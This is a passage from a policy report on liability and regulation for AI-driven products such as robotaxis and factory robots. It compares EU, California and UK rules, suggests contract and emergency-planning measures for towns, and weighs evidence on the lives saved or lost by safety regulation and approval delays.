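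Proving even that could be hard with a learned program, so the directive helps the injured person in two ways. A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a worker and leaves no record of why. The Machinery Regulation will require such a machine to be able to record its safety decisions and keep the data for a year, but only for the authorities, so the injured worker would have to ask a court to order its disclosure.

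If a hacker exploits a defect in a car and someone is injured, the manufacturer owes the injured person full compensation, although it can try to recover money from others. If the car wasn't defective because its security was as good as people were entitled to expect, the injured person may have a claim only against the hacker, whom the police may never find. The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

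The directive doesn't cover property used only for work, or financial losses without injury or damage. A family could claim for a flooded cellar, but the town couldn't claim for its ruined pump, and a shop couldn't claim for customers it lost while robotaxis blocked the street. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

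Robotaxis fall largely outside this scheme. The Machinery Regulation excludes road vehicles, and Faegre Drinker's *September 2026 EU Compliance Deadlines for Connected Product Manufacturers* warns that motor-vehicle products need separate analysis under the Cyber Resilience Act. Europe regulates the safety and security of cars mainly through vehicle approval rules. The Product Liability Directive does apply to robotaxis.

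### How California and Britain differ

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, police in the state can send the company a notice of the offence. The DMV can use the notice, which is not a fine, as evidence for a permit restriction like the one that barred Waymo from freeways. California therefore regulates a driverless car's decisions mainly through the company's permit to operate. Injured people still have to sue under ordinary state law or settle.

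Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will make an authorised company responsible in advance for how each self-driving car drives, and prosecutors can't charge the person in the driving seat for how the car drives itself. The Act requires a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. In 2025, the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. Under a 2018 law, injured people can claim from the car's insurer, which then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to prove a defect first, so they should get paid sooner than under the EU directive.

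The Omnibus's machinery amendment also applies in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, so a factory robot in Belfast comes under EU rules that don't apply to one in Liverpool.

### What a town can do without the power to approve

California's DMV and Public Utilities Commission, not the city, decide whether robotaxis can use San Francisco's streets. Most towns have no say in approving factory robots or drones either, but they can still use their contracts, records and emergency plans.

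CISA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Smart Cities*, which agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends secure design, control of suppliers and the ability to keep services running. In a contract for the pump scheduler, a town could turn this advice into specific terms:

- The supplier fits a high-water switch that the scheduler can't reprogram, and leaves the hand switch in place.
- It provides security repairs for as long as the town expects to use the equipment.
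- It lists every modem and remote account, and removes them when the contract ends.
- It gives the town the original records after an incident, not a summary.
- It pays for damage to the town's own property, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

A small town may have little bargaining power. Several towns could buy together on the same terms, but if they bought the same system, one flaw could affect them all.

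A town may own places that robotaxi companies want to use, even though it doesn't buy their services. In 2025, San Francisco's city-owned airport gave Waymo a permit to operate in stages, starting with trained staff behind the wheel and opening to the public only in later stages.

Towns should also keep their own incident records, because companies' reports can be incomplete. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report about the October 2023 crash and agreed to pay a \$500,000 penalty. The report left out that its car had dragged the woman. Fire and ambulance crews can note where a vehicle blocked them, for how long, and whether a person was driving, so that robotaxis can be compared with human-driven vehicles. Such records may not persuade regulators. San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 cases of interference by August 2023, when the state commission still voted to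 let Cruise and Waymo expand.

An emergency plan should work even if nobody at the company answers the phone. It can list the streets that must stay clear, the tow firms that can handle an empty electric car, and the forecast conditions under which the town will ask companies to pause service, as San Francisco did in November. For drones, it should name the nearest police with the training and legal power to disable one. A joint exercise with the companies would test whether the plan can handle fifty stopped cars rather than one.

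### Do rules reduce harm, and what does delay cost?

Most of the EU requirements do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect. The best evidence comes from regulating older technology. In 2012, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones they had not inspected. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent more, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the inspectors chose at random, the inspections probably caused the difference. The study provides less evidence about the effect of rules that nobody checks.

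The US road safety regulator estimated in 2015 that seat belts, airbags and other car safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Rules required most of these technologies, but manufacturers would have installed some anyway, so regulation accounts for only some of the lives saved. Regulators can also approve unsafe designs, as the US aviation regulator did when it certified the 737 MAX with MCAS flight-control software that relied on one sensor.

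The main objection to strict approval is that people die during the delay in crashes that driverless cars would have prevented. In 2017, Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled the release of driverless cars that were only 10 percent safer than human drivers. In almost all of their scenarios, early release saved more lives than waiting for much safer cars, sometimes more than half a million over several decades. The model uses average deaths per mile, so it gives little weight to a flaw or an attack that affects a whole fleet at once.

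If a one-year delay at the start pushes back every later stage of a fleet's growth by a year, it eventually loses a full year of the mature fleet's benefit, even though the small initial fleet would have prevented few deaths. Suppose that benefit is 40 lives saved a year, and that the mature fleet also has a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that kills 5,000 people. A one-year review that halves this chance saves 25 lives a year on average and makes up for the delay in less than two years. If only one review in ten finds a flaw whose correction halves the chance, the average saving is 2.5 lives a year, and making up for the delay takes 16 years.

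The case for a delay depends on how likely it is to reveal a problem. A year of paperwork that doesn't change the cars only leads to more deaths. Restricting the cars on particular roads or in particular weather does less harm than a general delay, because they can keep driving, and the company can keep learning, wherever there is good evidence that the cars are safe.
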